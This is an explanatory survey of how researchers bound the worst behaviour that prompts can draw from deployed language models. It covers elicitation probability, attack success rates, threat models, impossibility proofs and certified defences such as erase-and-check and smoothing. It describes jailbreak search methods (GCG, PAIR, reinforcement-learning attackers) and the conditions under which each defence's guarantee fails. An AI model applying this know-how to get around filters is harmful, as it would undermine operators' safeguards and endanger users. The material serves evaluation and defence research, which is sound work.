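# Estimating the limits of what prompts can make a deployed language model do

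## What is being bounded, and for which attacker

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies offer these models to the public as chat assistants and through programming interfaces, and train them to decline certain requests, such as for help making a nerve agent. Some prompts get the help anyway. An adversarial prompt is an input written by a person or optimised by a program to make a model behave as its developer did not intend. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse.

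Developers and governments want to know the worst behavior that prompts can produce in a deployed language model. Anyone can try a few thousand prompts and record the worst result, but nobody can try them all, so any claim about the worst possible result is an inference. That inference is hard to judge without knowing exactly what is being estimated and for which attacker.

### Answers as random draws

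At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model samples one. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one try and compliance on the next. The prompt and the sampling settings together determine the probability distribution over answers. One such setting is temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling.

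*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the elicitation probability p(x) of a prompt x, which is the chance that one sampled answer to x shows the target behaviour. This equals the average of B(o) over the answers o that the model would give to x, where B(o) is 1 if o shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples of declining or rewards it for declining. This lowers the probability of a compliant answer to a harmful request, though seldom to zero. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from Meta. With one answer per request, they counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, at the default temperature of a common program for running models, 25 of the 50 requests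 yielded at least one answer that their stricter automated judge counted as a success, though some of the output was incoherent or off topic. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Even 100 refusals in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an elicitation probability of nearly 3%.

### The bare model and the product around it

Most people use a model through a product. The product's operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user cannot edit. Filters, usually smaller models that classify text as allowed or forbidden, check each request and answer. The operator can also restrict or ban accounts. Safeguards are refusal training together with the filters and account controls around a deployed model. Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that training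 adjusts, so its effects remain when the model is run without the filters and account controls.

Deployments of the same model can differ greatly. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. When Fable's filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the worst answer a Fable user can get depends on both models and the filter. The target can also depend on who sends the prompt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company has assessed as higher risk.

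A result for the bare model does not carry over to the product without further argument. Filters may stop a prompt that works on the bare model, but the product may also open channels that the test left out. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, separates the system prompt, the message history, the user's prompt, tool definitions and results, and follow-up turns. An attacker may be able to write to several of these. Companies also update closed models silently, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, so a measurement holds for the version running that day.

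### The worst case over a set of prompts

Fix a behaviour B and a set P of prompts that the attacker may send. The quantity at stake is the highest elicitation probability over the whole of P:

V(P) = the maximum of p(x) over all x in P.

A lower bound is a value that V(P) cannot fall below, and an upper bound is a value that it cannot exceed. One prompt in P with an elicitation probability of 0.2 proves that V(P) is at least 0.2. Further testing can raise this lower bound, but no number of failed prompts establishes an upper bound, because an untested prompt might work.

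Testing every possible prompt is impractical even for short inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Restricting the search to known tricks still leaves many combinations. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks and counted over 10^8 valid ways to combine them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, from June 2026, reports that testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and found no jailbreak that worked broadly. The company still thought it likely that someone would eventually find one.

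B must be chosen carefully. Rando and colleagues mention the trivial attack of asking a model to repeat a harmful text that the prompt already contains. If B depends only on the words of the answer, and P contains every text, this attack makes V(P) close to 1 for any model that can copy, whether or not the model is dangerous.

Even the lower bound depends on who or what judges the answers, so it is reliable only if someone has checked that the successes are real. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and tried them on three models, for a total of 150 cases. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases counted 144 successes, while one that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4. For Vicuna, one of the three models, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English. Repeated sampling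 makes such errors worse. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers, it has about a 63% chance of finding at least one "success" among 100 of them.

### A model with five prompts

Suppose a model accepts only five prompts. A user can send any of them, and a tester can also write the opening words of the answer, which the model then continues. The elicitation probabilities in this example are invented.

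| Prompt | Sent as it stands | With the opening of the answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

For the user, P is the middle column and V(P) is 0.30. A tester who tries prompts 1 to 4 unmodified finds a maximum of 0.02. This shows that the worst case is at least 2%, but reporting 2% as the worst case would understate it by a factor of fifteen.

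If the tester can use both columns, the ten combinations include the user's five, so the largest value among the ten is at least the largest among the five. A tester who tries all ten finds a maximum of 0.60 and can conclude that V(P) is at most 0.60, though this bound is loose.

The conclusion holds only if the larger set contains everything the prompts can do and the search covers all of that set. If the tester uses both columns but stops after prompt 3, the highest value is 0.20, below the true 0.30. If the tester searches the whole right-hand column but skips the middle one, the result is 0.60, which exceeds 0.30 only by luck. Had the right-hand entry for prompt 4 been 0.25, the result would have been 0.25, which is too low. This can happen because more control does not always produce a higher value. Prompt 5, for example, does worse with a supplied opening than without one.

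In a table this small, the larger set is pointless, because anyone who has tried all ten combinations has also tried the five that matter and could just read off 0.30. The larger set is useful only when it is easier to cover completely than the smaller one. For example, mathematical analysis may be able to cover a continuous region of numerical inputs but not the scattered points inside it that correspond to real texts.

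Testers can take more control of a model in several ways. An input-space attack changes only the text or media that go into the model. A system-level intervention changes parts of the input that users normally can't reach, such as the system prompt, planted earlier turns or the start of the answer. Model tampering changes the weights, or the internal activations that the model computes while answering. A fine-tuning attack is a form of tampering that trains the model further, often on few examples, to remove refusals or restore a suppressed ability. Some developers also have a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests and never trained to refuse, which gives a rough idea of what a perfect jailbreak would unlock.

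In practice, tests with such powers don't meet the two conditions. Testing a fine-tuned model on a standard list of questions differs from testing the original model on every possible prompt, and nobody searches all possible fine-tunings. Such a test may still give a conservative estimate, meaning one that has usually exceeded the success of prompts but hasn't been proven to always do so. The idea comes from engineering, where designers test a structure beyond the load they expect it to carry, and Che and colleagues apply it to language models. The analogy is imperfect because prompts and fine-tuning don't share a single scale the way loads do, where a floor that holds ten tonnes will also hold five.

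### Worst prompt, success rate and cost

Published studies rarely report V(P). They usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attack obtains the target behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts requests, not attacks. ASR@N is the share of test requests that yield at least one success within N attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 60% when p = 0.01 and N = 90.

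V(P) and ASR@N can rank the same two models in opposite order. For example, two imaginary models might be tested on the same 100 requests, each sent in one fixed wording. On the first model, every request has an elicitation probability of 0.01. On the second, one request always works and the other 99 never do. V(P), the elicitation probability of the worst prompt, is 0.01 for the first model and 1 for the second. With one attempt per request, both have an expected ASR of 1%. With 90 attempts per request, ASR@90 is about 60% for the first model and still 1% for the second. Which model is safer depends on whether the concern is a persistent attacker who may want any of the 100 requests answered, or the one request that always works on the second model.

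Chouldechova and colleagues found this confusion in a published comparison on Llama 2. A method that varies the sampling settings had an ASR of 89%, while one that optimises a string of characters at the end of the request had 31%. But the first figure came from choosing among 392 answers per request and the second from a single answer. With 392 tries, a request with an elicitation probability of 0.01 succeeds at least once 98% of the time. The researchers also resampled unaltered requests 50 times each at a very high temperature and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, with a somewhat different judge. Much of an attack's measured success may therefore come from repeated sampling rather than from its design.

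An attack's success rate also depends on its settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that reporting only the best setting hides how typical that performance is. This is a fair objection when comparing attacks, but a lower bound on the worst case should use the result from the best setting.

Another quantity to bound is the time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak, which is one reusable jailbreak that works on most requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold for "most". Timm and colleagues require an ASR above 75% in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system, and over 7 hours on the later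 one. A yes-or-no record of whether a universal jailbreak exists would miss this roughly fortyfold increase in time.

When the quantity being bounded is the time or money an attack takes, a success gives an upper bound instead of a lower one. If an expert succeeds after 7 hours, an expert of that skill needs at most 7 hours. Timm and colleagues estimate that their random search needs about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for the model Grok 4.5. Where they found none, as with Claude Fable 5, they give a statistical lower bound on the cost of their own search procedure. An attacker with a better method might pay less.

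### Parts of a threat model

A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, access, knowledge, budget and ability to adapt. If P means the prompts that this attacker could actually end up sending, each of these assumptions affects P.

The goal determines B and the requests in the prompts. It can matter as much as the choice of model, since the UK AI Security Institute has often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse than within it.

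Three 2026 papers on jailbreaks give the attacker different access to the system, so their results describe different maxima. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* confines every attack to a single user message. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak robustness, also considers "white-box" attackers, who can read the model's weights and compute how small changes to the input would alter its output, but it rules out fine-tuning and supplying the start of the answer. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* lets the attacker alter the model's internal outputs as it runs, and restricts its claims to bare models.

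An attacker's knowledge and budget determine how much of the permitted set they can reach. The attacker in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) knows the general techniques but nothing about the target's architecture or training, may use a second model to rewrite prompts, and has a fixed number of queries. The number of queries can determine which attack does better in a comparison. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeatedly rewriting the request beat a science-fiction template by 32 percentage points. After they equalised the number of answers allowed and cut the rewriting from five parallel searches to one, rewriting trailed the template by 50 points.

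Attackers also differ in their ability to adapt. Static attacks are fixed in advance, while an attacker using adaptive attacks revises them based on the target's responses. The formula for N attempts above assumes a constant chance of success, so it does not describe an attacker who learns along the way. Timm and colleagues deliberately leave out adaptive methods, so a model that passes their test has been tested only against static attacks.

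A study may also restrict P to naturalistic prompts, which read like something an ordinary user might send, even if a search produced them. This excludes most of what automated optimisation finds, which Rando and colleagues describe as typically gibberish. The restriction suits a developer who worries more about what millions of customers will run into by accident than about attackers.

Shrinking P never raises V(P). For the same target, a lower bound for a weak attacker therefore also holds for any attacker who can send everything the weak one can, and an upper bound for a strong attacker also holds for any attacker who can send only some of the strong one's prompts. The reverse inferences fail. If someone with access to the weights finds a gibberish string that triggers a behaviour, that does not show that an ordinary user will ever encounter the behaviour. Such a string may also exist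 even if ordinary users have never triggered the behaviour.

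## What mathematical proofs establish

A proof, unlike testing, can cover every prompt in P at once. Some proofs show that a bad prompt exists, which gives a lower bound on V(P). Others show that no prompt of a certain kind can succeed, which gives an upper bound. Both kinds rest on assumptions about the model or the attacker that may be false for a given product.

### How a long prompt can bring out rare behaviour

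Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that bad prompts exist for a certain class of models. Their framework, called Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They study the expected score of the next sentence the model writes after a given prompt.

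The framework treats the model P as a mixture of two text generators:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is ill-behaved, with an expected score that stays at or below some negative number γ whatever text came before. P₊ is well-behaved. The weight of P₋ before any prompt is α. Refusal training may make α tiny, but the proof assumes it is above zero.

A prompt s changes the two weights according to Bayes' rule:

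new odds of P₋ against P₊ = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Here P₋(s) is the probability that P₋ would generate the text s. If s is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊, the odds shift towards P₋, and the model continues the text as P₋ would.

Wolf and colleagues construct such a prompt by sampling sentences from P₋ itself. They assume that each sentence adds, on average, more than a fixed amount β to the log odds, a property they call distinguishability. The odds then grow exponentially with the number of sentences, so the prompt length an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

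For example, suppose P₋ starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence raises its log-odds by 0.5 nats (natural-log units). The log-odds start at −13.8, so it takes about 28 sentences to reach even odds (13.8/0.5 = 27.6), and ten more give P₋ over 99% of the weight. If P₋ were a thousand times rarer at the start, reaching even odds would take 42 sentences.

The theorem guarantees that some prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences brings the expected score below γ + ε. With ε = 0.1, the prompt in the example is about 35 sentences long. If γ is −0.8, the expected score is then below −0.7. No sentence can score lower than −1, so the next sentence must be bad at least 70% of the time. In the earlier notation, V(P) is at least 0.7.

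Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common protections, with some extra assumptions for the first two. A system prompt full of well-behaved text makes bad behavior less likely, so the attacker needs additional text in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies have the same effect. An operator can also sample n answers and show only the best-behaved one, but this adds only (log n)/β to the length the attacker needs. In the example, if the operator picks the best of 100 answers, the attacker needs about nine more sentences.

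### Do real models meet the conditions?

This theorem requires the generator of a behaviour to have a fixed weight α. The popular reading that a prompt can trigger any behaviour with a nonzero probability is therefore too strong. Suppose a model writes a rude sentence once in a million sentences, at random, regardless of what came before. No prompt makes this model ruder, even though its rudeness has a nonzero probability. The theorem does not apply to it because a generator that stays rude for n sentences could have a weight of only about (1/1,000,000)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

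The mixture assumption therefore rules out some models. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, but the assumption also requires the bad part to stay bad after every possible text and to keep a fixed initial weight. Language models come closer to satisfying this than the randomly rude model does, because they tend to continue in the style of the preceding text.

Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract a true P₋ from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy on disagreeable statements and used it as a stand-in. They then prompted the original model with sentences from this copy. After about three sentences, the original had moved most of the way towards the copy's behaviour. A default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Across their experiments they estimated β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence and log(1/α) at 18 to 30,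 which puts the initial weight of the bad part between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Even so, these values imply prompts of only one to six sentences.

The experiment supports the reweighting mechanism for the two behaviours tested, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Both are matters of tone and opinion, which a few lines of text can easily set. It is less clear that detailed technical help follows the same pattern, especially since the theorem covers only the next sentence and not a long, correct answer.

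The two generators also have to remain distinguishable as the prompt grows. If the difference between them faded quickly enough, the odds would level off and no prompt length would suffice. The estimated β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before refusal training. This may mean that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

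The prompt must also fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. A window of 20 sentences would block the 28-sentence attack in the example but not the attack on Llama 2. Current windows hold thousands of sentences.

The theorem also omits filters, which is a bigger gap. It describes a model with fixed weights and no surrounding system. The prompts in the proof consist of ill-behaved text, which input filters are designed to detect, and an output filter could still block the answer. The lower bound therefore applies to the model without filters, and only if that model fits the framework.

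### An argument from learning theory

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Mission Impossible* using a different method. They split each prompt into a concept, such as a cake recipe, and a query, the wording around it, and let the attacker change only the query. They use tools from PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data.

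The first theorem concerns the model before refusal training. Error is the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average error over all prompts is r, and a share h of prompts concerns harmful subjects, then the average error on the harmful prompts is at most r/h, because at worst all the error falls on them. With r = 0.02 and h = 10%, the average error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2, so the model reproduces harmful material quite faithfully. With h = 1%, the bound is 2, which is above the maximum possible error and therefore places no limit on it.

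The second theorem, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", concerns the model after refusal training. For one harmful concept, picture every possible distribution over answers as a point in a space. Some of these points form a harmful zone, where the total probability of harmful answers is at least p. The attacker can reword the query to move the model's point a distance ε towards this zone. The theorem then states that a jailbreak exists with probability at least

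1 − γₛ(1 − Φ(a))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number a increases with ε and with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The factor γₛ measures how densely training concentrates models in the region that the attacker cannot reach.

Su and colleagues assume the attacker's power to change the output instead of deriving it from how models process text, which is the weak point of their argument. Refusal training is supposed to make rewording less effective, which would reduce ε, and to concentrate models in the safe region, which would increase γₛ. A large enough γₛ pushes the bound below zero. The theorem gives conditions under which jailbreaks are likely, but a developer would need to measure ε and γₛ to know whether a particular model meets them. The probability also refers to a model drawn at random from those that training might produce, rather than the specific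 model a company ships.

A change to training based on the theory enlarges the safe region. It lowered the average attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 42% to 37%. This is a modest gain, and it doesn't test whether jailbreaks are unavoidable.

### What prompts can make a fixed model compute

Another line of theory concerns what a model with fixed weights can compute. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. (The transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models.) The proof is about one suitable transformer, and a trained commercial model may be nothing like it. But it does show that knowing only that a model is a transformer of a certain size is not enough to limit what prompts can make it do. An upper bound has to use the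 model's particular weights or something outside the model.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, use the model's weights. They borrow the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems. Here, the reachable set is all the outputs that a prompt of at most k tokens can produce when some other text is fixed.

One theorem concerns a single self-attention layer, the component that passes information between token positions. The layer's output at each position is the sum of contributions from the fixed text and the prompt. To reach a target output, the prompt must cancel any part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the target. A prompt of k tokens can cancel at most k times a constant, which one can calculate from the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the vectors that represent tokens. If the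 part to cancel is larger than that, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target.

This upper bound holds for all short prompts, but it becomes looser as prompts get longer. A language model also stacks dozens of such layers with other operations in between, and Bhargava and colleagues list extending the result to full transformer blocks as an open problem.

They also searched for prompts on three complete models, Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. The task was to make a chosen token the most likely continuation of a Wikipedia excerpt by adding up to ten tokens before the excerpt. They succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model already considered most likely. When they drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens by likelihood, they succeeded 46% of the time on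 Falcon-7B. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four or fewer added tokens.

These are lower bounds on what prompts can reach, because the search may have missed prompts for the other 54% of targets. The results show that a very low starting probability is poor protection, at least for single tokens.

### A certified defence, step by step

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack in a stated class gets past it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, give a simple example called erase-and-check. It needs a filter that labels texts as harmful or harmless, and a number d that the operator chooses. The basic version works as follows:

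1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a certain harmful request when it arrives alone, and an attacker appends six tokens of gibberish that would normally fool the filter. After six deletions, only the original request remains, and the filter flags it. The same is true of every suffix of up to d tokens, however the attacker found it. If d is 20, running the filter 21 times is enough to catch the request followed by any of the 10^100 strings of 20 tokens counted earlier.

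The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unmodified requests, which is easy to measure. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, it flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public dataset. An attacker who adds up to d tokens at the end of these requests can therefore get at most 8% of them past erase-and-check. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained on 400 of the requests, flagged all of the other 120. That result is still consistent with a miss rate of about 2.5% on similar requests, and the rate could be worse on other kinds of requests.

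The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 40 tokens with d = 20, the procedure needs 21 runs if tokens can only be added at the end. If the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere, the procedure has to try deleting every possible block, which takes about 600 runs. If the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt, it has to try deleting every subset of up to 20 tokens, which takes more than 600 billion runs. Using DistilBERT on a data-centre chip, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover two scattered tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six.

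More checks also cause more false alarms, because a harmless prompt passes only if the filter clears every shortened version of it. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens there were few false alarms, and the two filters let through 97% and 98% of harmless prompts. Llama 2 raised more false alarms when blocks could appear anywhere. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. This still caught over 90% of the attacks they generated, but it loses the guarantee, because the sample may not include the version with exactly the attack removed.

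The erase-and-check guarantee does not cover paraphrase. The proof requires the original request to remain word for word once the added tokens are erased. If the attacker rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages, no deletion restores the version that the filter detects. Changing a single word inside the request voids the guarantee, although the filter may well still flag the new wording. The guarantee also lapses if the attacker adds more than d tokens. It is thus an upper bound for a narrow set of prompts, which excludes most jailbreaks that people write by hand.

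### Certificates based on random changes

Randomised smoothing can cover changes to the request itself. The operator makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model or a filter on each, and acts on the average or majority result.

SmoothLLM, an early defence, alters random characters in a prompt to try to break a fragile adversarial suffix. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out its certificate, which assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning it fails whenever k or more of its characters change. The defender cannot enforce this assumption because it concerns the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested it on Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. Attack success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed but did not reach zero.

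They propose a weaker assumption, that a suffix still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes. On Llama 2, for attacks that optimise a string of characters, their fitted curve for this probability falls to 5% at six changed characters. From this they calculate that a vote over ten copies guarantees a defence rate of at least 95%. The guarantee holds only if attacks behave like those used to fit the curve and the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

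The calculation also requires each suffix to fail 95% of the time. But an average success rate of 5% could instead mean that one suffix in twenty works despite every alteration, and no number of copies would help against that suffix.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, smooth a harmfulness detector and calculate how far its average score can fall when an attacker replaces d tokens, without assuming how the attack works. The simplest version hides each token with probability b. With probability b^d, all d replaced tokens are hidden, and the detector receives the same input as it would for the original request. The average score can therefore fall by at most 1 − b^d.

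For example, suppose b = 0.9 and the detector gives the original request an average score of 0.95. With five replaced tokens, the score is at least 0.95 − (1 − 0.59) = 0.54, which is still above a threshold of 0.5. With six, the guarantee fails. The detector has to reach 0.95 with nine-tenths of the request hidden.

A variant that swaps tokens for random ones does somewhat better. On AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the detector, Chen and colleagues certify an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. With Llama-3-8B as the detector and the attacker confined to a suffix, the average is 6.41. A normal paraphrase changes more than two tokens, so these certificates do not cover it either. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee more from the average score on the original request alone, so further progress would need additional facts about the detector.

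Chen and colleagues also attacked several defences with full access to the model and the defence. Nearly all of 50 requests succeeded against defences without randomness, but 62% to 88% of the answers were still refusals when the defence was randomised. They do not take this as evidence of safety, because a 20-token suffix should be long enough to change how a detector classifies the request. They suspect that the randomness merely makes the search for an attack harder. The true worst case is unknown for attacks between the handful of tokens that the certificates cover and the 20 tokens used in the failed attacks.

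Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* presents a defence that needs no access to a model's weights, so an operator could use it with a closed model. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues certify Llama-3 against changes to a limited number of tokens in the part of the prompt that the attacker controls. They report that their method cut the measured success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, though the 1.2% is not the guaranteed rate.

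### A bound that covers every prompt

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound that holds for all prompts of any length. Its method, VALID, is for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. It uses a capable model L and a small "guide" model G, which the operator trains only on text about the intended subject.

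L writes an answer y to the prompt x. The system then compares the probability of y under the two models. It releases the answer only if

L(y given x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a threshold that the operator sets. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines.

If L gives y a probability above 2^(kN) × G(y), the system never releases y. Otherwise, each try produces y with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most T tries, so the chance of releasing y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound holds whatever an attacker does to L, and it does not depend on the prompt because G assigns probabilities to answers without using the prompt.

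Emde and colleagues built a medical system with Llama-3-8B as L and tested it on answers about other subjects. At a setting that wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers, the bound was below 10^−10 for 95% of the off-topic ones. They also required the bound to stay below a fixed limit for every off-topic answer in the test set. The system's score on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with a limit of 10^−5 and to 47.7% with a limit of 10^−10.

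These numbers are less reassuring than they look, because each one bounds the chance of a single exact text, while V(P) for a harmful behaviour depends on the combined probability of all the texts that show it. Suppose G gives each token of a 100-token answer an average probability of 2^−8, k is 5 and the system tries once. The bound for that answer is 2^−300, or less than 10^−90. If a writer had eight acceptable choices for each token, there would be 8^100 = 2^300 versions of the answer. Their bounds would add up to 1, so together they would not limit the chance of the behaviour. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the sum over all unwanted answers, and they certify a finite test set instead.

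The method also cannot stop bad answers within the intended subject. And because G does not depend on the question, a tax chatbot could tell someone to shower "once a year", since that is a normal answer to a question about tax returns.

### Which results apply to deployed models

The certificates for erase-and-check, smoothed detectors and VALID can hold for real products. Their proofs concern the procedure around the model, so an operator who runs the procedure gets the guarantee without needing to understand the model. SmoothLLM is an exception because its guarantee also depends on the attacker's suffixes being fragile.

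The theorems of Wolf and colleagues and of Su and colleagues describe idealised models. They would apply to a deployed model if someone showed that it met their conditions, but the experiments on Llama 2 only make this plausible for a few behaviours. The control theorem covers one layer of a model, and the universal transformer in the computability proof need not resemble any commercial system. The prompts that Bhargava and colleagues found work on complete models, but those models are small and old, and each prompt controls only one token.

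For a general-purpose assistant, none of these works gives a useful upper bound on V(P) when P contains every prompt and B includes every way of giving harmful help. Erase-and-check and smoothing get their guarantees by restricting P to small changes to known requests, and VALID by restricting B to one exact text at a time.

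## Searching for the worst adversarial prompt

Because proofs don't provide a useful upper bound, evaluators usually search for bad prompts directly. This gives a lower bound on V(P). The quality of the search determines how close that bound is to the true maximum, and several published searches have fallen far short.

### Four ways to search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes prompts, scores the results, keeps the most promising prompts and uses them to propose more. Methods differ in what guides the loop and how much access to the model they need.

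Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023, looks for a string of tokens to add to a request. The evaluator chooses a target text, usually an agreeable opening for the answer, and the program tries to minimise the loss

L(x) = −log p(target text, given the request followed by x)

where x is the added string. A loss of 0.7 means that the model writes the target text about half the time. The gradient of the loss estimates, for each position in the string, which replacement tokens would lower it most. The program tests a batch of replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Nasr and colleagues note that the original settings use 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a string of 20 tokens. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so nobody outside the company can run GCG directly on a closed model.

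GCG can miss the worst prompt for several reasons. Its estimates are rough because a gradient describes small, continuous changes, while replacing a token is a jump. The program can also get stuck at a string that no single replacement improves. Finally, producing the target text doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because a model may open agreeably and then refuse. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack programs of this type, includes a task with a solution known in advance, which was to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly chosen ones. An instruction to repeat the ten tokens would work, but of all the agents in the experiments, only GPT-5.5 found it.

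In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), one language model rewrites the request, the target answers, and a judge model decides whether the attack worked. The rewriting model sees the target's answer and tries again. PAIR needs only the access a user has, but its search covers only the prompts the rewriting model produces, and it relies on the judge to recognise success. Nasr and colleagues built a more elaborate version that keeps a pool of past attempts, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write variations on them, and uses a critic model to score the results from 1 to 10. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 permitted queries.

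Reinforcement learning goes further by updating the attacking model's weights so that high-scoring prompts become more likely. Investigator agents, which look for ordinary-looking prompts, can also be trained this way. In the version by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker has five tries per session, sees the target's answer and a score after each, and goes through 32 sessions per test case. Some of the scores used the target's probabilities for particular words, which many products do not reveal. A score that only records success or failure gives the attacker no guidance until something works, but a finer score can mislead it. Against a defence called StruQ, for example, the attacker found that repeating a string many times raised its score. This happened because language models tend to copy repeated text, so it revealed little about the defence.

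Skilled people can search for adversarial prompts using only a text box. They can read an answer, guess why an attempt failed and try something unrelated to their earlier attempts. In 2025, Rando and colleagues judged that people were still better than programs at finding worst-case inputs. But people are slow and expensive, and their skill varies widely.

### Getting a model to say that 2 + 2 = 5

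In an early test, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) used a harmless task with an obvious right answer. For *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, they inserted misleading text into simple addition problems. One model wrote an argument for a chosen wrong sum, such as 2 + 2 = 5. The researchers gave the argument to a second model and kept it only if that model stated the wrong sum. One successful argument started from the correct sum, 2 + 2 = 4, and then "set" 4 equal to 5.

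The attacks worked on every model Freeman and colleagues tested, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Getting a model to give one particular wrong answer was almost as easy as getting any wrong answer, and larger errors were usually easier to induce than small ones. Within the PaLM 2 family, bigger models were not clearly more robust. Arguments written by GPT-4 were the most effective against all the models, and the Claude models resisted best. Training against the attacks helped, but the researchers could not make a model fully robust.

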